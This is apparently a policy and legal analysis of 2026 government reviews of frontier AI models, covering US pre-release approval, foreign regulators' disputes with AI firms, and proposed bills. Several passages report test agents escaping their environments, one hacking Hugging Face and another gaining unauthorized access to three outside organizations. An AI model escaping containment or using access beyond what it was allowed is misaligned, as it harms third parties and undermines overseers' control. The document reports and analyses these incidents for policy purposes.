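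Anthropic is trying to replace the standard that officials applied in June. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The criteria are how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. The government has not committed to using the scale, and Lutnick's letter lets him reimpose the license requirement without it.

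## When does a voluntary review become a requirement?

Two weeks after an export control order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, each with the government's approval. OpenAI had agreed to this at officials' request, without an order from any agency, under a new policy that describes review before release as voluntary. A developer's ability to refuse such a request depends more on how it expects officials to respond than on the policy's wording.

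### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would designate any model above a certain threshold a "covered frontier model".

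Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that get the model early. The government gets access before the trusted partners do, so the public may wait longer than a month for the model.

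The order's section on these reviews ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer applies only to that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the export control powers that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used against Anthropic ten days later. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

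The voluntary review was a compromise. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Some people in the discussions wanted a mandatory review. A source told Axios that Sacks secured the voluntary version and the 30-day limit (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary system has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

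### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch. It thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

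Altman told OpenAI's employees on June 24 that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relies on reporting by The Information, adds that Lutnick called Altman after OpenAI had already told senior officials about the limited release. Lutnick warned the company not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. Axios' source gave a milder version, in which Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. In both versions, Lutnick expected an approval that the executive order does not require.

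The preview of GPT-5.6 began on June 26. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said it shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. The Commerce Department's testing center evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI began offering the model to everyone on July 9, after the administration approved a broad release. Altman told CNBC that the process had been a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve (Quartz, 2026).

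### Why OpenAI agreed

OpenAI announced the restrictions and objected to them in the same post, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). It wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It had agreed because it saw a short preview as the "strongest path to broader availability" within weeks, while it helped the administration develop a "repeatable process" for later models. Altman gave a further reason on July 9, saying that a company that wants broad access to powerful models has to be confident in its safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

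The restrictions lasted 13 days. If OpenAI had refused, Lutnick could have sent it a letter like the one he had sent Anthropic, whose Fable 5 was still offline when the preview began. So agreeing was probably better for OpenAI than refusing, even leaving aside later demands. OpenAI also had other business with the government. Altman confirmed on the day of the general release that they were still discussing a possible government stake in the company.

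Still, Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so the order against Anthropic did not start that cooperation. The order more likely affected how much control OpenAI would accept.

OpenAI objected in a blog post to try to keep its concession from becoming a precedent, but the post gave officials little reason to expect the company to refuse next time.

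### The unpublished framework

By early July the government was negotiating with developers over benchmarks, timelines, and who should get new models in the United States and abroad, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). The administration finished a framework by its August 1 deadline, and on August 4 officials went through it at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies who attended agreed to the framework.

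The White House does not plan to publish the framework. People briefed at the meetings described its main terms to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered model is closed-source, state-of-the-art and a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two terms.
- During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it. Even the developer's own employees have limited access.
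- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.
- Developers should submit models that are close to release, not early versions.
- The framework does not apply to open models, which anyone can download and run.

This definition seems broader than the executive order's, which depends only on cyber capabilities. The limit on employees' access could also burden developers that use unreleased models in their own work. The exemption for open models may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering ending it.

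Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) cites an unnamed White House official, who explained the secrecy by saying that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

*White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. They include the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for national security secrets, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. When asked for the legal authority behind the framework, the government identified a draft executive order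 from May and withheld that too. The public therefore doesn't know which statute, if any, the government is relying on.

### Did the exception become routine?

Government testing before release now seems normal for the largest developers. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Anthropic had promised the government early access to future models when it restored Fable 5. Anthropic called this "collaboration", but Constellation Research wrote in *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it "probably looks like regulation to most of us". Before that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to give a federal standards agency access to major models before and after their release.

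Government approval of individual customers was new, and it outlasted the GPT-5.6 preview. The government's list of withheld records includes 28 messages to AI laboratories, dated from June 25 to September 17. The messages name the trusted partners that officials had cleared for early access to a covered model, chosen from customer lists the laboratories had submitted. The list does not identify the laboratories or the models, and the June messages may concern GPT-5.6 or Mythos 5. The last message came ten weeks after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, so OpenAI's objection had not ended the practice.

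It is less clear whether officials still hold back general releases. On September 3 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety policy. GPT-5.6 had not reached that level, so officials had a better reason for a long delay with Astra. Yet OpenAI planned to offer Astra to paying customers within days of giving it to a limited set of organizations. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI itself had slowed the release to add safety tests and kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

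The government may now finish its review before a launch, out of public view, or OpenAI may have adopted restrictions it expected officials to request. In the second case, the GPT-5.6 episode influenced the Astra release without any new demand. Real concern about the model would have led to much the same launch, so Astra is weak evidence either way.

### The case that this is licensing

A license is permission that a company needs before it acts. Critics argue that a developer effectively needs a license, even if no law requires one, when a release without permission would probably bring a penalty. Lutnick's order to Anthropic showed what the penalty could be, and officials did not have to repeat the threat to OpenAI.

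Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told *Fortune* that the government was turning existing powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the country had had an "informal" licensing system since Anthropic announced Mythos. Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the title of an October article in *The Many Open Questions*.

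Companies' private comments support this view. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting, says that industry representatives wanted clearer rules in June but were wary of pressing the White House because it might respond with export controls. In August, a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

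| | Typical licensing law | The 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply | Set by statute | None |
| Standard for approval | Published | Classified benchmark and unpublished framework |
| Releasing without approval | Illegal | Legal, though an export control order could follow |
| Appeal | To the agency and then a court | None under the executive order |

Many critics consider the informal system worse than a licensing law. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favor one company over another and nobody could prove it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based".

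Secrecy may also help the largest developers, which have seen the rules. Smaller laboratories told Nolan they worried that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" models. By September a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). But small and open-source developers also benefit from being left out, because they can release models without waiting for a review.

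### The case that companies still have a choice

The biggest difference between this system and licensing is that a developer that releases a covered model without telling anyone breaks no law (third row of the table). OpenAI described its own restrictions as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Both companies had shared models for testing before anyone threatened them with export controls, so their cooperation now does not prove that officials coerced them.

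The government has a good reason to ask to review models before release. A model that can find unknown software flaws might help attackers within hours of its release, whereas a few weeks of early access would let banks, hospitals and utilities repair their systems first. Congress had passed no law for such reviews by the summer. Officials asked companies to cooperate because this was quicker than waiting for legislation and easier on developers than binding orders issued under powers meant for other purposes.

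Developers can benefit too. The framework caps the government's review at 30 days, whereas Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice in June. Some companies wanted more formality. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said there was a "real need for a formal process" to replace one-off decisions about each release.

The framework leaves key terms undefined, so developers can't tell exactly which models it covers. Passing a review also may not protect a model after launch, since the government had helped test Fable 5 before ordering its withdrawal.

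The review is legally voluntary, and voluntary in practice for most developers because their models are open or not advanced enough to qualify. For the few companies with the strongest closed models, it is closer to a requirement. They can bargain over the timing and the customer list, but refusing the review might lead to an export control order. The best evidence that they have a real choice would be a leading developer declining the review and releasing its model without penalty, but none is known to have tried.

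### Requests backed by threats

US courts have long recognized that officials can use a request to get around limits on their power. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles that it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books or fine anyone. It thanked the distributor for cooperating but reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions, and a police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what he had done about the books. He stopped selling them. The Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional, observing that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats".

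*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. Maria Vullo, who headed New York's Department of Financial Services, allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups such as the National Rifle Association. The Court unanimously allowed the NRA's lawsuit to continue. Officials may criticize a group and urge others to avoid it, but they may not punish or suppress speech by threatening to use their powers. To distinguish persuasion from threats, courts consider the official's tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned any consequences.

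Some of these factors would help a developer in OpenAI's position, since Lutnick controlled export licensing and had used it against a direct competitor 12 days before Altman told employees about the restrictions. But neither report of Lutnick's call mentions a penalty, and OpenAI said publicly that it was cooperating voluntarily, both of which would hurt its case.

The developer would also have to show that the government was targeting speech. The Rhode Island commission objected to what was in the books, and Vullo allegedly wanted to punish the NRA for its views. Officials restricted GPT-5.6 because people might use it against computer systems. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. But OpenAI was selling access to a model on its own servers, not publishing code, and courts have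 not settled whether selling such access counts as speech.

If a court did not regard the release as speech, the developer could argue that officials had exceeded their legal powers. But courts usually review only an agency's final decisions, and an informal request rarely qualifies. The government could answer that it had made no decision and that the company had been free to ignore the request.

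### Why a company that agrees rarely produces a ruling

A company that has agreed to a request would find it hard to challenge that request in court. It would have to tell a judge that it acted under threat after telling its customers that it cooperated willingly, and it would be suing officials who will review its next model.

A lawsuit may also take longer than the limits it challenges. The limits on GPT-5.6 ended after 13 days, while Anthropic's case against the Pentagon moved quickly and still took 17 days to reach a first order. Courts can rule on a dispute that is already over if it was too short to litigate and is likely to happen again to the same party. Repeated reviews of one developer's models might meet that test, but the developer would still have to want a ruling more than it wanted good relations with the government.

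The publishers in *Bantam Books* and the NRA in *Vullo* sued because they were harmed when a business they relied on gave in to government pressure. The businesses that gave in did not sue. Customers kept off the list for GPT-5.6 could have tried a similar suit.

The Supreme Court made such lawsuits harder in *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*. Two states and several social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Court rejected their request for an order against the officials without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. It found that the plaintiffs had not shown that the government, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause them further harm.

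An excluded OpenAI customer could prove part of this more easily because OpenAI announced that it had limited the preview at the government's request. But the customer would struggle to show that it was likely to be excluded again, especially when the government keeps secret the names of trusted partners and the rules for choosing them.

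## Do companies respond differently to governments outside the United States?

In four disputes with governments outside the United States between 2023 and 2026, over ChatGPT in Italy, Grok in several countries, police referrals in Canada and escaped test agents in the European Union, no company simply refused. In the first three, the company changed its product or its rules within a month. For an American developer, refusing these governments should be less risky than refusing the US government, because they can usually act only against its business in their own territory, while the US government has broader powers over it. But these governments mostly wanted more safeguards, and none asked a developer to drop limits it cared about, as the Pentagon did. The cases are therefore weak evidence of whether companies would refuse a foreign government on principle.

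### Italy and ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and parts of credit card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began an inquiry and on March 30 ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Garante also suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about it, produced false information about them and did not check users' ages.

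OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Its executives met the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, by video on April 5 and then asked it to lift its order. On April 11, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. To restore the service, OpenAI had to meet seven of them by April 30, including a notice explaining how it trained on personal data, ways for people to object or have errors corrected, and an age check. The other two, a plan for stronger age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

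ChatGPT returned on April 28, 29 days after the first order. OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that it was "excited to welcome" its Italian users back. It told the authority that it was still researching how to correct false statements about people, and it offered a form for requesting erasure.

Several of the conditions applied "at least" to people connecting from Italy, so OpenAI could have limited those changes to Italy. Instead, it gave all European users a form to keep their chats out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. On April 25, it also began giving users worldwide a switch that did the same thing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023). OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* described the switch as easier to use than the existing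 opt-out process. Italy may therefore have only hastened a change the company already wanted.

OpenAI followed the authority's wishes less closely once the service was back. The authority had insisted on agreeing the content of the media campaign in advance, but on May 15 OpenAI ran newspaper notices and an interview with its chief technology officer without that agreement. The authority objected three days later. The decision that ended the investigation, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), describes the dispute.

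That decision fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. OpenAI challenged it in the Court of Rome, which suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations. Under the GDPR, a company deals chiefly with the regulator of the country where it has its main EU office, and Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority for OpenAI.

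Although OpenAI cooperated in 2023, it later contested the fine and won. The judgment does not decide whether the training was lawful. But by the time of the judgment, other regulators had known for almost three years that one national authority could take a leading chatbot offline and get changes to it within a month.

### Sexualized images made with Grok

In early January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real people into sexualized images on X, the social network xAI owns. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, said Grok had produced such images of children as well as adults. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on the weekend of January 10.

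On January 12 Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect people in the United Kingdom from illegal content. Platforms that break the act can be fined up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, blocked by court order. Elon Musk said that Britain wanted to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

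X still gave way within three days. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that X said Grok would stop "undressing" real people in jurisdictions where this is illegal. Ofcom (2026) described the change without mentioning a geographic limit, so parts of it may have applied more widely.

Ofcom welcomed the concession but continued to investigate, and Britain's data protection regulator opened its own inquiry, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. On January 26 the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a case under the Digital Services Act. That law obliges large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, as RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains.

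X tied its promised restriction to each country's law, and a month later xAI similarly used the law as its limit when it accepted "all lawful use" of Grok by the Pentagon. This means the company doesn't have to decide for itself which images are wrong, but any government can get the restriction by making the images illegal. The EU has since gone further and prohibited AI systems that generate sexually explicit content without consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

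### When to tell the Canadian police

In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated system flagged it and staff reviewed it. The company did not tell the police because it had seen no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on February 24. He and his colleagues relied on the threat of legislation rather than an existing legal duty. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said that if changes did not come "very quickly", the government would make them itself, The Logic reported. The government could do so through two planned bills, on privacy and online harms.

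Two days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, replied to Solomon in writing that the company had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI would consider a referral. OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, referrals to local helplines, and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI had found the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public.

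The ministers wanted more, and on March 4 Altman spoke with Solomon. Solomon said Altman had agreed to review previously flagged cases under the new criteria, according to Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*. OpenAI did not confirm this when BetaKit asked (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reports Solomon as saying that Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" by April 10.

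Canada was not responsible for all of these changes, since O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with outside experts several months earlier. It is clearer that the ministers obtained the police contact and the institute's access. The police contact is specific to Canada, but the criteria seem to apply everywhere, since the letter describes them as OpenAI's general protocol.

The ministers had a strong case for stepping in because OpenAI had information that might have helped the police, and nobody outside the company could check how it decided what to report. But a lower reporting threshold sends more private conversations to the police, including those of people who would never have hurt anyone. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argued for more transparency instead of police reporting. He warned that regulating chatbots through an online harms law could revive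 the surveillance concerns that had forced the government to rethink an earlier proposal. OpenAI's voluntary change, which did not require a vote in Parliament, raises the same concern.

### The European Commission and the escaped agents

During tests in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A model from Anthropic gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the European Commission's AI Office documents about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

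Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the European Commission, which was still assessing their answers in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission might open formal proceedings that month or in January. Neither company is known to have promised the Commission any change.

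The Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, those that can perform many different tasks, since August 2, 2026. Before then it had to rely on developers' willingness to help. It can now:

- Demand documents and information by a deadline.
- Test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for the source code, the weights and any access that the developer's own employees have, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).
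- Ask a developer to fix a violation, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as the European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out.
- Fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million.

The Commission can enforce the third power itself by fining a developer that ignores a request. It can also fine a developer for withholding information or giving misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The FTC, by contrast, has to go to court to enforce its subpoenas.

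Developers get procedural rights in return. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. The company can see the documents behind the findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company can also offer commitments to reduce a risk. If the Commission accepts them, they become binding and the case can end, but the Commission may reopen it if the company breaks them. Because only the Commission enforces these rules, there should be no dispute over which regulator is in charge, the issue on which Italy lost. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* says having a single enforcer should also give model developers more certainty about fines.

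### What a company gains by resisting a settled process

Refusing the Commission would do little to prevent later demands, because its powers cover every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. If complying raises the yearly probability of a further demand by only 0.1, instead of the 0.5 in the earlier invented example, the future savings from refusing fall from $225 million to $45 million. Refusing still costs $180 million more today, before any fine.

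Complying with the European Commission is also less risky than complying with the Commerce Department was for Anthropic in June, when nobody knew what the department might ask for next. The AI Act limits what the Commission can demand, and a developer that hands over its records can still argue that it broke no rule.

The companies have more reason to dispute what the law means. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both agents escaped during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the act covers the incidents. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

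Each side has a reasonable argument. If developers had to answer to a regulator for every failed experiment, they might run fewer difficult tests, and the exemption exists to protect such work. But the people whose systems the agents hacked were not part of any experiment. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* notes that the act also requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Those duties would be much weaker if they began only at release.

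A ruling from the Court of Justice would settle the exemption's limits for every developer, so both sides have reason to litigate if they expect a favorable precedent and to avoid a ruling if they don't. They could end this case with binding commitments, which would leave those limits undecided.

In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if it initially finds that the developer broke the act. A developer facing such an order would be in much the same position as Anthropic on June 12, with the important difference that the Commission would have to identify a violation. The Commission has not yet used this power in a public case, so the claim that the European process is more predictable rests mostly on the text of the act.

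### Does one concession lead to another?

| Case | Legal basis | Company's first response | Where the change applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT | GDPR order | Service blocked at once, restored with changes after 29 days | Some tools across Europe, one worldwide |
| Grok images | UK Online Safety Act, EU Digital Services Act | Restriction within 3 days of Ofcom's investigation | Where the images are illegal, perhaps more widely |
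| Canada and police referrals | None, but a threat of legislation | Written promises 2 days after the meeting | Police contact in Canada, referral criteria apparently everywhere |
| EU and escaped agents | AI Act | Documents, then answers to formal requests | No change known |

The dates of regulators' actions on ChatGPT give little support to the idea that concessions to one government encourage demands from others. If they did, similar demands should come soon after a concession. Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation into ChatGPT on April 4, 2023, and European data protection authorities set up a joint task force on April 13. Both steps followed Italy's order but came before ChatGPT's return to Italy showed what OpenAI would concede. Regulators seem to have reacted to Italy's action, or to the same worries about ChatGPT, rather than to OpenAI's compliance.

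Shared events also explain the timing in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic received the FTC's subpoenas and the Commission's requests in the same month, after a summer of security incidents. The FTC had begun its inquiry before either company answered the Commission.

The terms also differ. Italy wanted notices and opt-outs, Canada wanted police referrals, and the Commission is asking how companies contain their models. OpenAI's promise to Canada to reassess its detection of violent users most closely matches the Commission's later questions about monitoring. But the Commission asked several developers, and its questions also fit duties already in EU law.

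Concessions did not satisfy the governments that received them. Solomon asked for more within a week of OpenAI's letter, Ofcom continued its investigation, and the Italian authority imposed a fine 18 months after it let ChatGPT return. These governments might have pressed harder if the companies had refused, but a company that concedes to end a dispute should still expect further demands or penalties from the same government.

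Four public cases can't rule out that concessions to one government lead to concessions to others. Governments may make similar requests in private, and an official who saw OpenAI give way in Ottawa may expect a quicker answer.

### The Brussels effect and country-by-country limits

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence over rules outside its borders. Companies adopt strict European rules for access to a large market, then apply them everywhere if keeping two versions would cost more. Other governments may later copy the rules into their own laws. The effect is strongest when a product is hard to divide between markets.

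A developer that runs a model on its own servers can easily vary some parts of the service by country. It can estimate a user's location from their internet address, then block access, hide a feature or add an age check there. Users can get around this with software that disguises their location, but regulators often accept an imperfect block. Location is much easier to check than nationality, which is why Anthropic could not comply with the June export order in the same way. Apple also limited a change to one country when it withdrew an encryption feature only in Britain.

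The Grok restriction fits this pattern, since X could filter images differently in each country and had a commercial reason to restrict them as little as possible. OpenAI had less reason to limit its data controls to Italy, because offering them to everyone was simple and customers outside Europe also cared about privacy.

Canada's case is harder to explain by market size, because its market is much smaller than the EU's. But a single standard is easier for the staff who review threats, and if OpenAI had warned the police only in Canada, it would have struggled to explain why after another shooting elsewhere.

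Of the four cases, the escaped agents are the most likely to produce a Brussels effect. A developer normally trains and tests a model once, then offers it in many countries, so it can't contain its agents more securely for Europeans alone. If OpenAI or Anthropic promised the Commission stronger test environments, the change would apply to the models it offers everywhere. The alternative would be to keep the model out of the EU and lose its European customers.

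A company can more easily agree to a government's demand when it can limit the change to that country and leave the product unchanged elsewhere. But once it has done this for one government, it can no longer tell others that such a change is technically impossible.

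## Can legislation settle what the disputes leave open?

After a year of contracts, orders and lawsuits, US law still has no settled answer to four questions about deployed systems:

- Can the government make a developer remove a model's limits? Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act for this in February but never did.
- When can the government withdraw a model? Lutnick lifted the June directive before any judge ruled on his authority.
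- What notice and evidence does it owe the developer? The two courts disagreed about this for the designations, and neither considered a withdrawal.
- Which military and surveillance uses are off limits, whoever supplies the model? A usage policy binds only the customers who accept it.

A statute could settle all four questions for every developer at once. The main AI bill before Congress has detailed rules on withdrawal, notice and evidence, but it does not deal with the other two questions.

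### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties. One of them, Erin Houchin, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House sent the bill to two committees, where it remained in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

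The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its effect on state laws.

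The July bill overrides less state law. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still pass laws to protect children and set rules for their own use of AI.

Section 8 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives help with weapons or cyberattacks that isn't publicly available elsewhere, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the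 control of its developer or user.

The secretary would start with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary must share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. A final order needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding.

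In June, by contrast, officials described their concern to Anthropic only verbally. Under Section 8, Lutnick would have had to write down his reasons and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. He might also have struggled to meet the definition, because if Anthropic's tests of Amazon's finding were right, Fable 5 gave attackers little help they could not get elsewhere.

But a court probably could not have stopped him in time. The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final order follows, except for claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The June directive lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have taken Fable 5 offline for just as long without any judge examining the evidence.

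The bill's most important protection for developers is a clause that makes Section 8 the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official used any other power to restrict a model for that reason. An official could try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as Chinese access to the model. The clause covers restrictions that rest "in whole or in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, which would help a developer when the official had mixed motives. But Anthropic's two lawsuits showed how differently judges can read the same evidence about motive.

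The clause also covers actions that have the "effect" of putting conditions on a model's release. A developer willing to sue might therefore use it against an informal request like the one OpenAI received over GPT-5.6.

Another criticism is that officials would learn about many dangers they could not act on. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that developers would have to report some incidents that caused no harm, such as the theft of a model's weights, but officials could intervene only when the risk is very large.

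### Two broader bills

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, planned to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, also on July 23. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. Developers would have to build the technical means to do this. The options in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) include moving an operation to a backup or to an earlier version of the technology.

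If the duty applied to models on classified networks, Anthropic would have to build the "kill switch" that Michael feared it already had. The bill also gives Homeland Security a power that the FRONTIER Act reserves for the commerce secretary, so Congress would have to reconcile the two before passing both.

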